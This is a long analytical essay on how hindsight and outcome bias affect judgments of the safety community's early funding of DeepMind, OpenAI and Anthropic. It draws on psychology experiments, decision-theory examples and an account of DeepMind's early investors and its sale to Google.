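# Hindsight bias and small samples in judging early support for AI labs

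## The decisions being judged and what makes a verdict fair

Three of the leading AI companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, got part of their early money, staff and reputation from people who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many of those people, and many onlookers, now argue over whether the help was a mistake. The argument is hard to settle because everyone in it knows much of what happened afterwards, nobody can observe what would have happened without that help, and there are only about three cases to learn from.

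The supporters came from the safety community, a loose network of researchers, donors and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. In 2010 the community was a small circle around two institutes, now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Larger donors arrived with effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. The biggest was the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It is not always clear who belongs to the community or shares responsibility for its decisions. Effective altruism took its name about a year after DeepMind opened, so some of its members accept neither credit nor blame for that company. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence and used to comment on the community's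 main web forum, so he was a member of the community as well as a beneficiary of its support.

Early lab support means money, introductions, staff, board service or public endorsement for an AI lab that did not yet lead the field. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, listed the main investments and grants and asked what would have happened without them. With the founding of OpenAI added, four decisions attract most of the argument:

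- From 2010: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the investors Peter Thiel and Elon Musk put early money into DeepMind.
- 2015: Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit with a mission to build safe AI.
- 2017: Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI and took a board seat, on the terms in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017).
- 2021 to 2022: Tallinn led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX followed with $500 million.

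These decisions each have a date and a signature, but they may not be the ones that mattered most. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Remmelt, guessed that people with effective altruist motives sped up AI by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, and thought the grant money had a tiny effect by comparison. Those career choices are harder to judge than a single grant because hundreds of people made them separately.

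In November 2026, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts said that pressure from shareholders could cloud safety decisions, such as whether to delay a risky model.

### The charge and the defence

Scott Alexander made the charge most forcefully in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He recalls that in the early 2010s, people worried about AI wanted above all to avoid a race. DeepMind was the only big AI company, and they hoped it would go slowly and get everything right. In his account, the founding of OpenAI ended that hope, and each advance since then has "burned timeline", meaning that it has brought forward the date at which AI becomes dangerous and left less time for alignment research, the work of making AI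 systems do what people intend. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, which cut the time left from twenty years to eight, though Alexander suspected they were overreacting. No company gained a lasting lead either, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. If all this is right, the safety community helped fund the race it most feared, staffed it and gave it credibility.

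Defenders answer that the labs would have come anyway and that the support made them safer. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* put the chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the 2017 grant at "effectively 0%". The commenter had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's director. Alexander made the case for safer labs in an earlier essay, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022). If the companies that listen to safety arguments slow down, he wrote, the lead passes to the firms just behind them, which care less. He asked readers whether they would rather see superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044, and admitted that he had made up the dates. Greenblatt thought the grant would be an excellent trade if it made the whole race 0.001 per cent faster and OpenAI 5 per cent more focused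 on alignment, but he believed the true speed-up was far larger.

Alexander wrote his two essays seven months apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. He had already written in the 2022 essay that OpenAI's creation "probably started a race", so the change of tone in the later one came mostly from giving more weight to something he had noticed before, rather than from hindsight.

Both sides must argue that the support had a strong effect in one respect and a weak effect in another. Critics must hold that it made the labs much faster but little more cautious. Defenders must hold that $30 million was too small to affect whether OpenAI existed or how fast it moved, yet enough to change how it behaved. Both positions are coherent. A board seat can give a funder influence out of proportion to the money given, and a respected endorsement can attract engineers who then do ordinary product work.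 But each position depends on a claim about how a particular kind of help worked, and each claim needs its own evidence.

### Good decisions and good results

Decision analysts distinguish the quality of a decision from its outcome, though people conflate the two in ordinary speech. Decision quality is how good a choice was given the information, options and odds available when someone made it. The outcome is what happened afterwards, including the effects of luck and other people's actions. A decision can be judged ex ante, from the viewpoint before the result was known, or ex post, from the viewpoint after. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards, who says that a decision is a bet whose merit depends on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

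Hindsight bias and outcome bias both make it harder to judge these decisions fairly. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once one knows a result, to think it was more predictable than it was, which distorts a judge's estimate of the odds. Someone who has watched OpenAI turn into a fast-moving commercial company may feel that anyone could have predicted this in 2017. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse according to its result, even when the judge knows the odds. Psychologists have found both biases in experiments, and both can affect the same verdict.

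A fair judge can still take results into account. Decision makers often have private information, meaning facts that they knew and the later judge does not, and a bad result can be legitimate evidence that those facts looked bad at the time. Baron and Hershey give the example of a space-shuttle accident: someone who knows nothing else about it may reasonably suspect bad decisions. The same reasoning applies to the labs. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the 2017 grant, but said on the same page that explaining its full thinking on the grant's size would be "prohibitively difficult". An outsider can therefore reasonably infer something about that thinking from how the grant turned out, though how much is a separate question.

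A decision can be good or bad, and so can its outcome, which gives four combinations. The names below, some of them from poker, come from statistician Mark Otto's 2026 Amstat News column, *Winning Isn't the Only Thing*.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision | Deserved win | Bad beat |
| Bad decision | Dumb luck | Just deserts |

Informed people have placed the 2017 grant in three of the four categories. In 2023, Greenblatt wrote that it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made, which would make it a deserved win. Stephen Fowler, whose 2024 post in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* started a long argument on the forum LessWrong, saw it as a case of just deserts. One commenter there called the grant great ex ante and probably net negative ex post, which would make it a bad beat. The fourth category, dumb luck, gets the least attention. Otto thinks it does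 the most damage, because people are rewarded before anyone notices that their reasoning was poor.

A bet with known odds shows how far decision and result can drift apart. Suppose it pays +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Its expected value, the average payoff over many repetitions, is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 7 − 3 = +4.

Anyone who can afford the loss should take an even-money bet with a 70 per cent chance of success. If someone makes three independent bets of this kind with equal stakes, all three succeed with probability 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, so at least one fails about 66 per cent of the time. All three fail with probability 0.3³, or about 2.7 per cent. Two or more fail about 22 per cent of the time, leaving the bettor behind even though every decision was good.

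Now suppose the judge doesn't know the odds and thinks it equally likely that the bettor took this bet or its mirror image, which wins only three times in ten. After one loss, the judge's confidence that the bet was a good one should fall from 50 per cent to 30, which is a real change but far from proof that the bet was bad. A judge who knew the odds should not change their assessment at all.

Decisions to support the labs are harder to judge fairly than the bet. Turning down the bet pays zero, so +4 is clearly better than refusing. With the labs, people dispute the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the decision had been different. Without the 2017 grant, OpenAI might have found another donor within weeks or run short of money at a bad moment, and the grant's value is different in each case.

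In a card game, players can work out a probability like the 0.7 by counting cards, but for a decision like the 2017 grant, people have to estimate it from a reference class, the set of cases they treat as similar enough to learn from together. People choose different reference classes. Fowler compared OpenAI with private companies in general, which have rarely turned down huge profits and power, and concluded that its drift away from safety was the default outcome. Open Philanthropy's staff compared the grant with other ambitious philanthropy, where a donor will spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

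The second comparison makes failure unsurprising, but it also depends on how bad failure can get. A donor might have one chance in ten of a result worth +100 and otherwise lose a stake of 1. The expected value is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = +9.1, so the bet is sound even though it fails nine times in ten. If failure instead means a loss of 20, because the money also sped up something dangerous, the expected value falls to 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, with the same chance of success. Much of the disagreement over whether early lab support was sound ex ante is about the size of that loss and whether the supporters counted it.

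Finally, unlike the bet, support for the labs has no final result yet. The supporters cared about whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe, and that question is still open. Judges know only the interim result, which is that the labs lead the field and are racing. Anthropic has been a very successful investment, with a valuation that rose from $623 million in Tallinn's 2021 round to more than $1 trillion at its listing, but that rise measures the return to shareholders and is little evidence of the company's effect on catastrophic risk.

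### Three questions in one verdict

People who say that supporting a lab was a mistake may mean that the decision was unsound, that it made the world worse than the alternative would have, or that the people who made it don't deserve trust with the next one.

Fowler's post moves quickly from a bad outcome to a judgment of the people behind the grant. He began with OpenAI's failure to put safety ahead of progress, called that failure predictable, and concluded that everyone involved in recommending the grant should be kept away from decisions about AI safety. A commenter called Buck restated the argument as a claim that the grant was so obviously bad when it was made that people should think much worse of everyone who made it, and Fowler accepted the summary. Buck thought this reasoning was legitimate in principle, but said it required proof that the grant was extremely obviously bad, which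 Fowler had not supplied. Buck seems right, because a poor result from a merely debatable grant would be weak evidence about anyone's judgment.

The soundness of a decision is best judged from what people wrote before the result. Another participant suggested that if the bad outcome really was the default, somebody should have said so at the time. But the same person admitted that, as a newcomer, they would have kept quiet and assumed that more experienced people had good reasons. A recorded objection is therefore good evidence that a danger was visible, but the lack of one is poor evidence that it wasn't.

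Judging a decision's effect on the world requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Careful reasoning at the time can't replace that estimate, because the soundness of a decision doesn't determine whether it helps or does harm.

Trust also depends on how the supporters used the influence they had bought, whether they noticed when things went wrong, and whether they changed their minds. One critic in the thread complained that, if the point of the grant was to gain a place inside OpenAI, Open Philanthropy handled this terribly. That criticism concerns the years after 2017 and could be fair even if the grant was wise. Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, argued in the opposite direction that people who have made a large mistake have usually learned from it, and that a field that removes its leaders after every error will always have inexperienced leaders.

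A fair verdict should also give some weight to sincerity. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points out that the heads of the AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good reply to the claim that the fear was a sales pitch from the start, but sincere people can still judge badly.

A fair verdict also depends on whom the early supporters are compared with. A donor who turned down a good opportunity in 2017 has no failed grant to explain, and nobody criticizes the decision online. If only the grants they make can damage people's reputations, the safest course for grantmakers is to make fewer grants, including fewer good ones.

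## Experiments on judging decisions once the result is known

Psychologists use different experiments to study hindsight bias and outcome bias. They test for hindsight bias by comparing how likely an event seems to people who know it happened and to people who don't. They test for outcome bias by describing the same decision and odds to everyone and varying only the result, so any difference in how people rate the decision must come from the result.

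### How likely an ending seems afterwards

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published the classic experiment on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted the paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and included reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited their tactics, and the older British commanders had learned to fight on the plains.

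One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence that presented one of four possible endings as the true one. Fischhoff gave each of these groups a different ending, so three of them were given a false one. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the passage. The table gives their average estimates for the Gurkha war, with 20 students in each group.

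| Ending | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these four, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24, students who believed an ending had happened rated it as more likely than other students did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The British victory produced the largest difference, so it exaggerates the typical effect.

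The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers became cautious only after several defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read no ending rated this fact 4.28, those who read of a British victory rated it 5.78, and those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. Similarly, when someone rereads an AI lab's early announcements today, the phrases that fit the lab's later history stand out.

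These results alone don't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the ending of a war is evidence about the war, and nobody can say what the true probability of a unique event was. Fischhoff therefore ran two more experiments in which he could check the students' answers against a known figure. In one, students who had read an ending tried to answer as they would have without it. In the other, they guessed the answers of students elsewhere who had not read one. They still overestimated the probability of the reported ending, by an average of 9.2 points when answering for themselves and 8.7 points when answering for others. Anyone who asks what a donor should have expected from OpenAI in 2015 is also trying to recover the view of someone who did not know the ending.

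Attempts to repeat the experiment in which students answered for themselves have given conflicting results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found the bias, with an average effect of d = 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The statistic d, known as Cohen's d, expresses the difference between two groups relative to the spread of individual answers:

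d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from their group's average. If answers follow a bell curve, d = 0.60 means that a random person who knows the ending will give it a higher probability than a random person who doesn't about 66 per cent of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. Chen and colleagues also used 608 participants to repeat a 1977 experiment in which people judged the results of scientific studies. They found an effect of d = 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

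Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who didn't. Their pooled estimate was d = 0.12, or about 53 per cent in the comparison above. The atlas lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. Both combined the test with a study of depressive symptoms, so they may come from one research project.

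The smaller sample in Brazil probably doesn't explain the disagreement. If the 431 people were split evenly into five groups, as in Fischhoff's original design, a comparison between two groups would detect an effect of 0.60 about 97 per cent of the time. The most obvious remaining explanations are differences in population and language. Fischhoff's own results were also uneven. Students who tried to ignore a British victory over the Gurkhas put its probability at 29.8 per cent, almost the same as the 29.4 per cent given by students who had never read of one. Hindsight bias is probably real, since it has turned up in many other settings, but its size in any particular judgment is uncertain, so nobody can correct a verdict on a lab by subtracting a fixed amount such as ten points.

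### Three kinds of hindsight

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, reviewed a literature of more than 800 papers and divided the bias into three levels:

- Memory distortion ("I said it would happen"): people misremember their own earlier forecast.
- Inevitability ("It had to happen"): people believe that circumstances left no room for another result.
- Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"): people believe that they personally could have predicted it.

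Roese and Vohs admit that there is still little evidence for separating the levels. The distinction is useful anyway, because different evidence applies to each level. An old email can show that someone misremembers a forecast but not whether OpenAI's commercial turn was inevitable.

Studies disagree about whether bad results increase or reduce hindsight bias. The review suggests that the effect may depend on whether the person judging had control over the result. People who were in charge tend to say they could never have seen the failure coming, which spares them blame, while bystanders tend to say they knew it all along, which makes them look perceptive. If this is right, donors who regret supporting a lab will understate how foreseeable its course was, and onlookers will overstate it.

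Roese and Vohs report that a result seems more inevitable in hindsight when people can explain it easily, and that the first explanation they think of usually involves somebody's deliberate actions rather than market forces. The history of the AI labs is easy to explain this way because it has a few famous founders and donors and a small number of dated decisions. Cheaper computing and published research are harder to fit into the story, though they may have done as much to start the race.

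### Rating the decision itself

Even a judge who remembered the odds perfectly could be unfair. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate the thinking behind decisions in 15 short medical cases. The scale ran from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with 0 meaning that the decision and its opposite were equally good.

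In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, it offered 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 expected years of life, compared with 10 painful years without it. The students' average rating of the decision was 0.85, or mild approval, when the operation succeeded and −0.05, close to neutral, when the man died.

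Baron and Hershey had students rate decisions in seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, and success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. Each student saw both versions of a case, some way apart, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it. When the two ratings differed, the successful version got the higher rating almost five times as often as the unsuccessful one. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results ought to count. Seven said no but still showed the bias. Four of the eight thought results had not influenced them, but all four had rated successes higher.

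The original heart-surgery experiment had a very small sample of twenty students. Its ratings of the physician differed by 0.90 with a standard deviation of about 1.70, which gives d = 0.53. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the case online with 692 people and found a larger effect, between d = 0.77 and d = 1.1. Among people who said that results should not count, the effect was still d = 0.64, although the plausible range was 0.21 to 1.08.

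The change in design probably explains much of the increase. Each person in the new study read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating to stay consistent. People who judge real decisions also see only one version of events. However, Aiyer and colleagues made people answer whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate the decision. This check ensured that people had read the case properly, but it may also have drawn their attention to the result.

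Readers may suspect that a physician knew more than the case describes, so Baron and Hershey also used money gambles in which a fair roulette wheel decided the result. In one, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

People also judge a decision partly by how the rejected option would have turned out. When the man took the $200, the students rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. With early lab support, nobody can observe how the rejected option would have turned out, so each judge can imagine an outcome that suits the verdict.

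Another experiment is relevant to whether people should lose influence after a bad result. Baron and Hershey told 29 students that the physician making the decision would not perform the operation and had no say in who did. The students still predicted that physicians whose patients did well would be more competent in future. The average difference was only 3.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but it should have been zero.

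### Founders and coaches

Outside the laboratory, people judge decisions that matter to them, but researchers have less control over what else varies. *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity* (Cassar and Craig, 2009) used survey interviews with Americans who were trying to start a business, and focused on 198 founders who later gave up. During the attempt, these founders put the chance that the business would be operating in five years at 77.3 per cent on average. After giving up, they recalled that it had started with a 58.8 per cent chance of becoming an operating business.

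The two questions were worded differently, but this strengthens the finding. A business has to open before it can survive for five years, so the recalled figure should have been higher. The timing of the interviews is a more serious problem, because the first took place when the attempt was already under way and some founders may really have been less confident at the start. Cassar and Craig also had no comparison group of founders who succeeded. The median recalled figure was exactly 50 per cent, which people might say if they had forgotten and were guessing.

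The founders remembered their earlier beliefs poorly, whether because of hindsight or plain forgetting. Their individual recollections missed the earlier figure by about 30 points on average, in one direction or the other. Founders who had run a business before did not show noticeably less bias. Recollections of what people expected from the AI labs a decade ago deserve similar caution, including those of people who now regret their support.

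Professional basketball offers a cleaner test because some games are so close that the result is almost pure luck. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) examined how coaches changed their strategy after wins and losses, and Joseph Price described the results in *The Blame Game* in Behavioral Scientist. Teams that win by one point and teams that lose by one point have nearly the same record in the five games before and after, so the result is very weak evidence of how good they are. Yet in data from more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17 per cent more likely to change their starting players after a close loss than after a close win.

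Coaches also reacted to the other team's free throws, unguarded shots that a coach can do almost nothing about. If the opponents made 80 per cent of these shots instead of 70 per cent, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is tiny but hard to explain except as a response to luck. The three economists estimated that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season, according to BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again*.

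Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the pattern in the same league and also found it in women's basketball, college basketball and American football, although it has weakened over time in some cases. A coach who fears being sacked may change the line-up to satisfy an owner who judges by results, which is a sensible response to the owner's bias. Grantmakers who have to answer critics face a similar temptation.

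For the labs, the coaches' mistake matters most after a close call, when a small accident could have changed the result. Such a result is weak evidence of how good the earlier decisions were.

### When the result should count

A judge can use a result to infer private information, and can use the results of a series of similar decisions to estimate the odds. Baron and Hershey designed their experiments to rule out both uses, but both apply when judging early support for AI labs.

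How much a disappointing result reveals about a supporter's private information depends on how much more likely that result was if the private facts were worrying. Suppose that a lab would have put profit first with probability 0.8 if its founders had privately seemed unreliable, and with probability 0.6 if they had seemed trustworthy. A judge who began with even odds should then put the chance that they had seemed unreliable at

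0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57 per cent.

That is only a small move from 50. The more inevitable a lab's drift towards profit was, the less we can infer from it about what the donors privately knew. Critics who say that any lab would have drifted therefore have to base their argument on public facts that the donors ignored.

A judge can treat the result as evidence of what a donor privately knew, but should give it less weight once emails or memos show those facts directly. Someone who takes a bad result as a sign of bad private information must also take a good result as a sign of good private information.

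Baron and Hershey use packs of cards to explain how someone can learn the odds from an outcome. A person who draws a red card from an ordinary pack learns nothing about the pack, because they already know that half the cards are red. A red card from a pack of unknown composition is informative. If every proportion of red cards seemed equally likely before the draw, one red card raises the expected proportion from 1/2 to 2/3.

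AI labs resemble the unknown pack because in 2010 nobody knew how often early investors who cared about safety would keep any influence over a lab that succeeded. The people who founded OpenAI in 2015 could learn something from DeepMind's experience, and Anthropic's backers in 2021 could learn from both, though there is only so much to learn from three connected labs. Because these lessons apply only to later decisions, it is fair to expect more foresight of Anthropic's first investors than of DeepMind's, who should not be blamed for not knowing what would happen to OpenAI.

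People find this kind of learning difficult even in a simple game. In their last experiment, Baron and Hershey asked students in a class on decision-making to imagine that a classmate was choosing packs for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown pack and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was sensible after a black card but a poor choice after a red one, because a red card made the unknown pack more attractive. The students should therefore have trusted the classmate more after two losses than after two wins. Instead, after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate keep choosing and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

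Roese and Vohs distinguish learning from bias by how the knowledge is used. A physician should use a new X-ray to treat a patient today, but it is unreasonable to expect an earlier physician to have known what only the later X-ray showed. Learning and bias can occur together. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an experiment by Groß and colleagues in which people who learned the correct values for some objects made better estimates for new ones, but also misremembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. Someone can therefore learn a lot from OpenAI's history and still be wrong about what was knowable in 2015.

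### What reduces hindsight bias

According to *I knew it all along*, Fischhoff found in 1977 that hindsight bias persisted even when people knew about it and were instructed to avoid it. Expertise does not reliably protect against it either. Roese and Vohs cite a 1991 analysis in which experts showed less hindsight bias, but a larger one from 2004 found no relation between expertise and the bias.

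The best-supported remedy for hindsight bias is to explain how other outcomes could have come about. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 experiment in which physicians read a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Some of the physicians first had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true. This group showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some. Similar exercises have worked in accounting, law and political analysis.

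Imagining alternative outcomes can also backfire. People who try to think of ten find it hard, and they take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs recommend two or three at most. An alternative that neatly explains the result can make it seem more inevitable, such as "if she had trained harder, she would have won" after a defeat.

Thoughts of this second kind are common in debates about lab support. Someone who asks what would have happened if Open Philanthropy had refused to fund OpenAI may become more convinced that the grant explains everything that followed. It would be better to assume the grant was made, imagine two other outcomes, such as OpenAI running out of money or remaining a small research group, and explain how each could have happened.

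Written forecasts give people a record to check their impressions against, though they don't stop the past from seeming obvious. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Up to six months later, when the same people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. Fischhoff and Beyth could detect the error only because they had kept the original answers.

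The case for written forecasts comes more from this reasoning than from trials comparing people who kept them with people who didn't. A record corrects false memories, but it can't show whether the forecast was reasonable, and it helps only if the forecast was specific. A warning from 2015 that a new lab "might start a race" would be hard to score today. If the forecast had instead given OpenAI a 30 per cent chance of taking outside investment by 2020, a reader could easily check whether that happened, but the single result wouldn't show whether 30 per cent was right.

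## DeepMind: the first investments, 2010 to 2014

DeepMind raised its first money in 2010, when hardly anyone was paying attention, so most accounts of the funding rest on interviews given after the company had succeeded. The fullest is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, the neuroscientist who founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. According to its publisher, Penguin Random House, Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis and also drew on his rivals and on Suleyman, who is now estranged from him. Talking to critics helps a biographer avoid a flattering account, but hindsight bias remains because the critics also know how DeepMind turned out.

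### The introduction and the first money

Hassabis wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do any intellectual task a person can. In August 2010 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on superhuman AI that Peter Thiel funded. *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019) reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2010 party at Thiel's house, where Hassabis, a former junior chess star, planned to win him over by talking about chess. It also reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the two men. Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI and was already warning about the dangers of advanced AI.

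Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, put in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) of the roughly £2 million DeepMind raised. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that this bought half the company. Musk and Tallinn invested later, and Tallinn has corrected people who thought he helped pay for the launch.

| Investor | Investment | What he said about his aims | When he said it |
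|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | £1.4 million in 2010, through Founders Fund | Feared that superhuman AI would take too long to arrive | 2009 |
| Elon Musk | A personal stake, around 2012 | Wanted to be closer to a technology that might be dangerous | After the sale to Google |
| Jaan Tallinn | About 1 per cent of the company, through the second and third rounds | Wanted to displace investors who did not care about safety | 2023 |

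Only Thiel stated his aim before investing, and it was not safety. But he had also given money to people who worried about AI, and *Timeline of AI safety* lists him and Tallinn as key funders of the field before 2013, so it is unclear whether he belonged to the safety community. The main enthusiast at Founders Fund was Luke Nosek, a partner who had championed its investment in Musk's rocket company SpaceX and, according to Mallaby, was looking for another Musk. In 2010, the safety community gave DeepMind an introduction and a place to speak, while most of the money came from people with other motives.

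Tallinn is the clearest example of an investor motivated by AI safety. He was sceptical about the danger from AI until he talked to Yudkowsky for four hours in 2009. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), he described his strategy as a wish to "displace money that doesn't care". He also wanted influence at labs that might take too much risk, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*. He gained it at DeepMind as an investor director, a board member who represents investors, according to the speaker's biography for *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2020), which says he had left the role.

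The displacement argument works only if other investors want to buy the same shares, and at DeepMind they may not have. Nosek had promised that Founders Fund would lead the third round, but at the last minute the firm declined and made only a supporting investment. If nobody else wanted Tallinn's shares, his money helped DeepMind grow without keeping anyone out. Even if others did want them, he kept a careless investor out of only 1 per cent of the company. The board seat is a better argument for his investment than displacement is.

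### How the bet looked in 2010

AGI sounded eccentric in 2010. Researchers had worked on AI for half a century without coming close to it, and Mallaby points out that software could not yet recognise a cat in a photo. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post on an angel investor's blog, quotes Hassabis recalling that the first funding was "very hard" to find. It defends the investors who refused, since DeepMind had no product or revenue. Hassabis had also closed his previous company, the games studio Elixir, in 2005 after several flops. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016, most researchers had expected such a win to take another ten years.

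Some of the people closest to the decision did expect AGI. In a recorded 2009 lecture, Legg predicted superintelligence by 2030 and warned that it might do things people could not control. In 2026, four years before that date, Mallaby called the prediction "unbelievably spot on". Legg may well prove right, but praise like this makes it seem that any sensible listener should have believed him in 2009. Success has also changed how people describe Elixir. Charles Matthews, who mentored Hassabis at Go in Cambridge, told Hodson he believed Hassabis had started the studio simply to gain experience as a manager, whereas an investor in 2010 would more likely have seen a failed company.

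The first investments in DeepMind were small by later standards. In 2012 Google won an auction for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his graduate students with a bid of $44 million, almost twenty times Thiel's first stake. After Google bought DeepMind, it spent nearly $1 billion a year on the lab's research, by Mallaby's estimate, or more each day than Thiel had first invested.

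Long odds and small sums excuse less than they seem to. Suppose that DeepMind had a 2 per cent chance of becoming a leading lab. Suppose also that, if it did, the early support would turn out to have made the world better by 100 units with probability *q*, because the lab was more careful, and otherwise worse by 100, because a dangerous technology came sooner. The expected effect of the support is

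0.02 × [100*q* − 100(1 − *q*)] = 4*q* − 2.

This is +0.4 if *q* is 0.6 and −0.4 if *q* is 0.4. Raising the chance of success from 2 to 20 per cent makes the effect ten times larger but does not make a harmful bet helpful. A supporter who cared about safety therefore needed to estimate *q*, which here depends mostly on whether a successful lab would still listen to the people who had helped it.

In 2010, nobody could learn from earlier AGI companies what usually happens to an early investment, but they could learn it from ordinary start-ups. Founders sell new shares to pay for growth, the early investors' portion shrinks, and success usually ends in a sale or a stock market listing. DeepMind followed this path. Hodson reports that its early investors earned a return of 5,000 per cent. If that figure applies to Thiel's first stake, the stake was worth about $115 million at the sale. That is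 roughly a fifth of the $600 million price Hodson gives, down from half the company at the start.

### The sale to Google

By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Hassabis had always told his staff that the company would stay independent. Metz and colleagues write that the bidding for Hinton's group changed his mind, because it showed how much large companies would pay for researchers. Hodson thinks Hassabis had a choice about whether to sell, since DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography describes tighter finances and reports that by late 2012 Thiel found AI too expensive and too mainstream to keep investing.

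The safety terms are better documented than most of this history because a reporter wrote about one of them at the time. On 26 January 2014, Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, cited two people familiar with the deal and reported that Google was paying more than $500 million and had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Later accounts give prices of up to $650 million and more detail on the terms. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Hodson, relying on an anonymous source, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever the lab created it.

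It is less certain why the founders chose Google. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered them more money but refused the conditions. *Book review* says that Hassabis mainly wanted Google's computing power, and that he thought Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. All of this may be true, but if the conditions decided the sale, the founders gave up money for safety, whereas if computing power decided it, they gave up almost nothing to get the conditions. Efrati's report confirms the ethics board but not the motive, and people who look back on such a choice may remember the nobler reason best.

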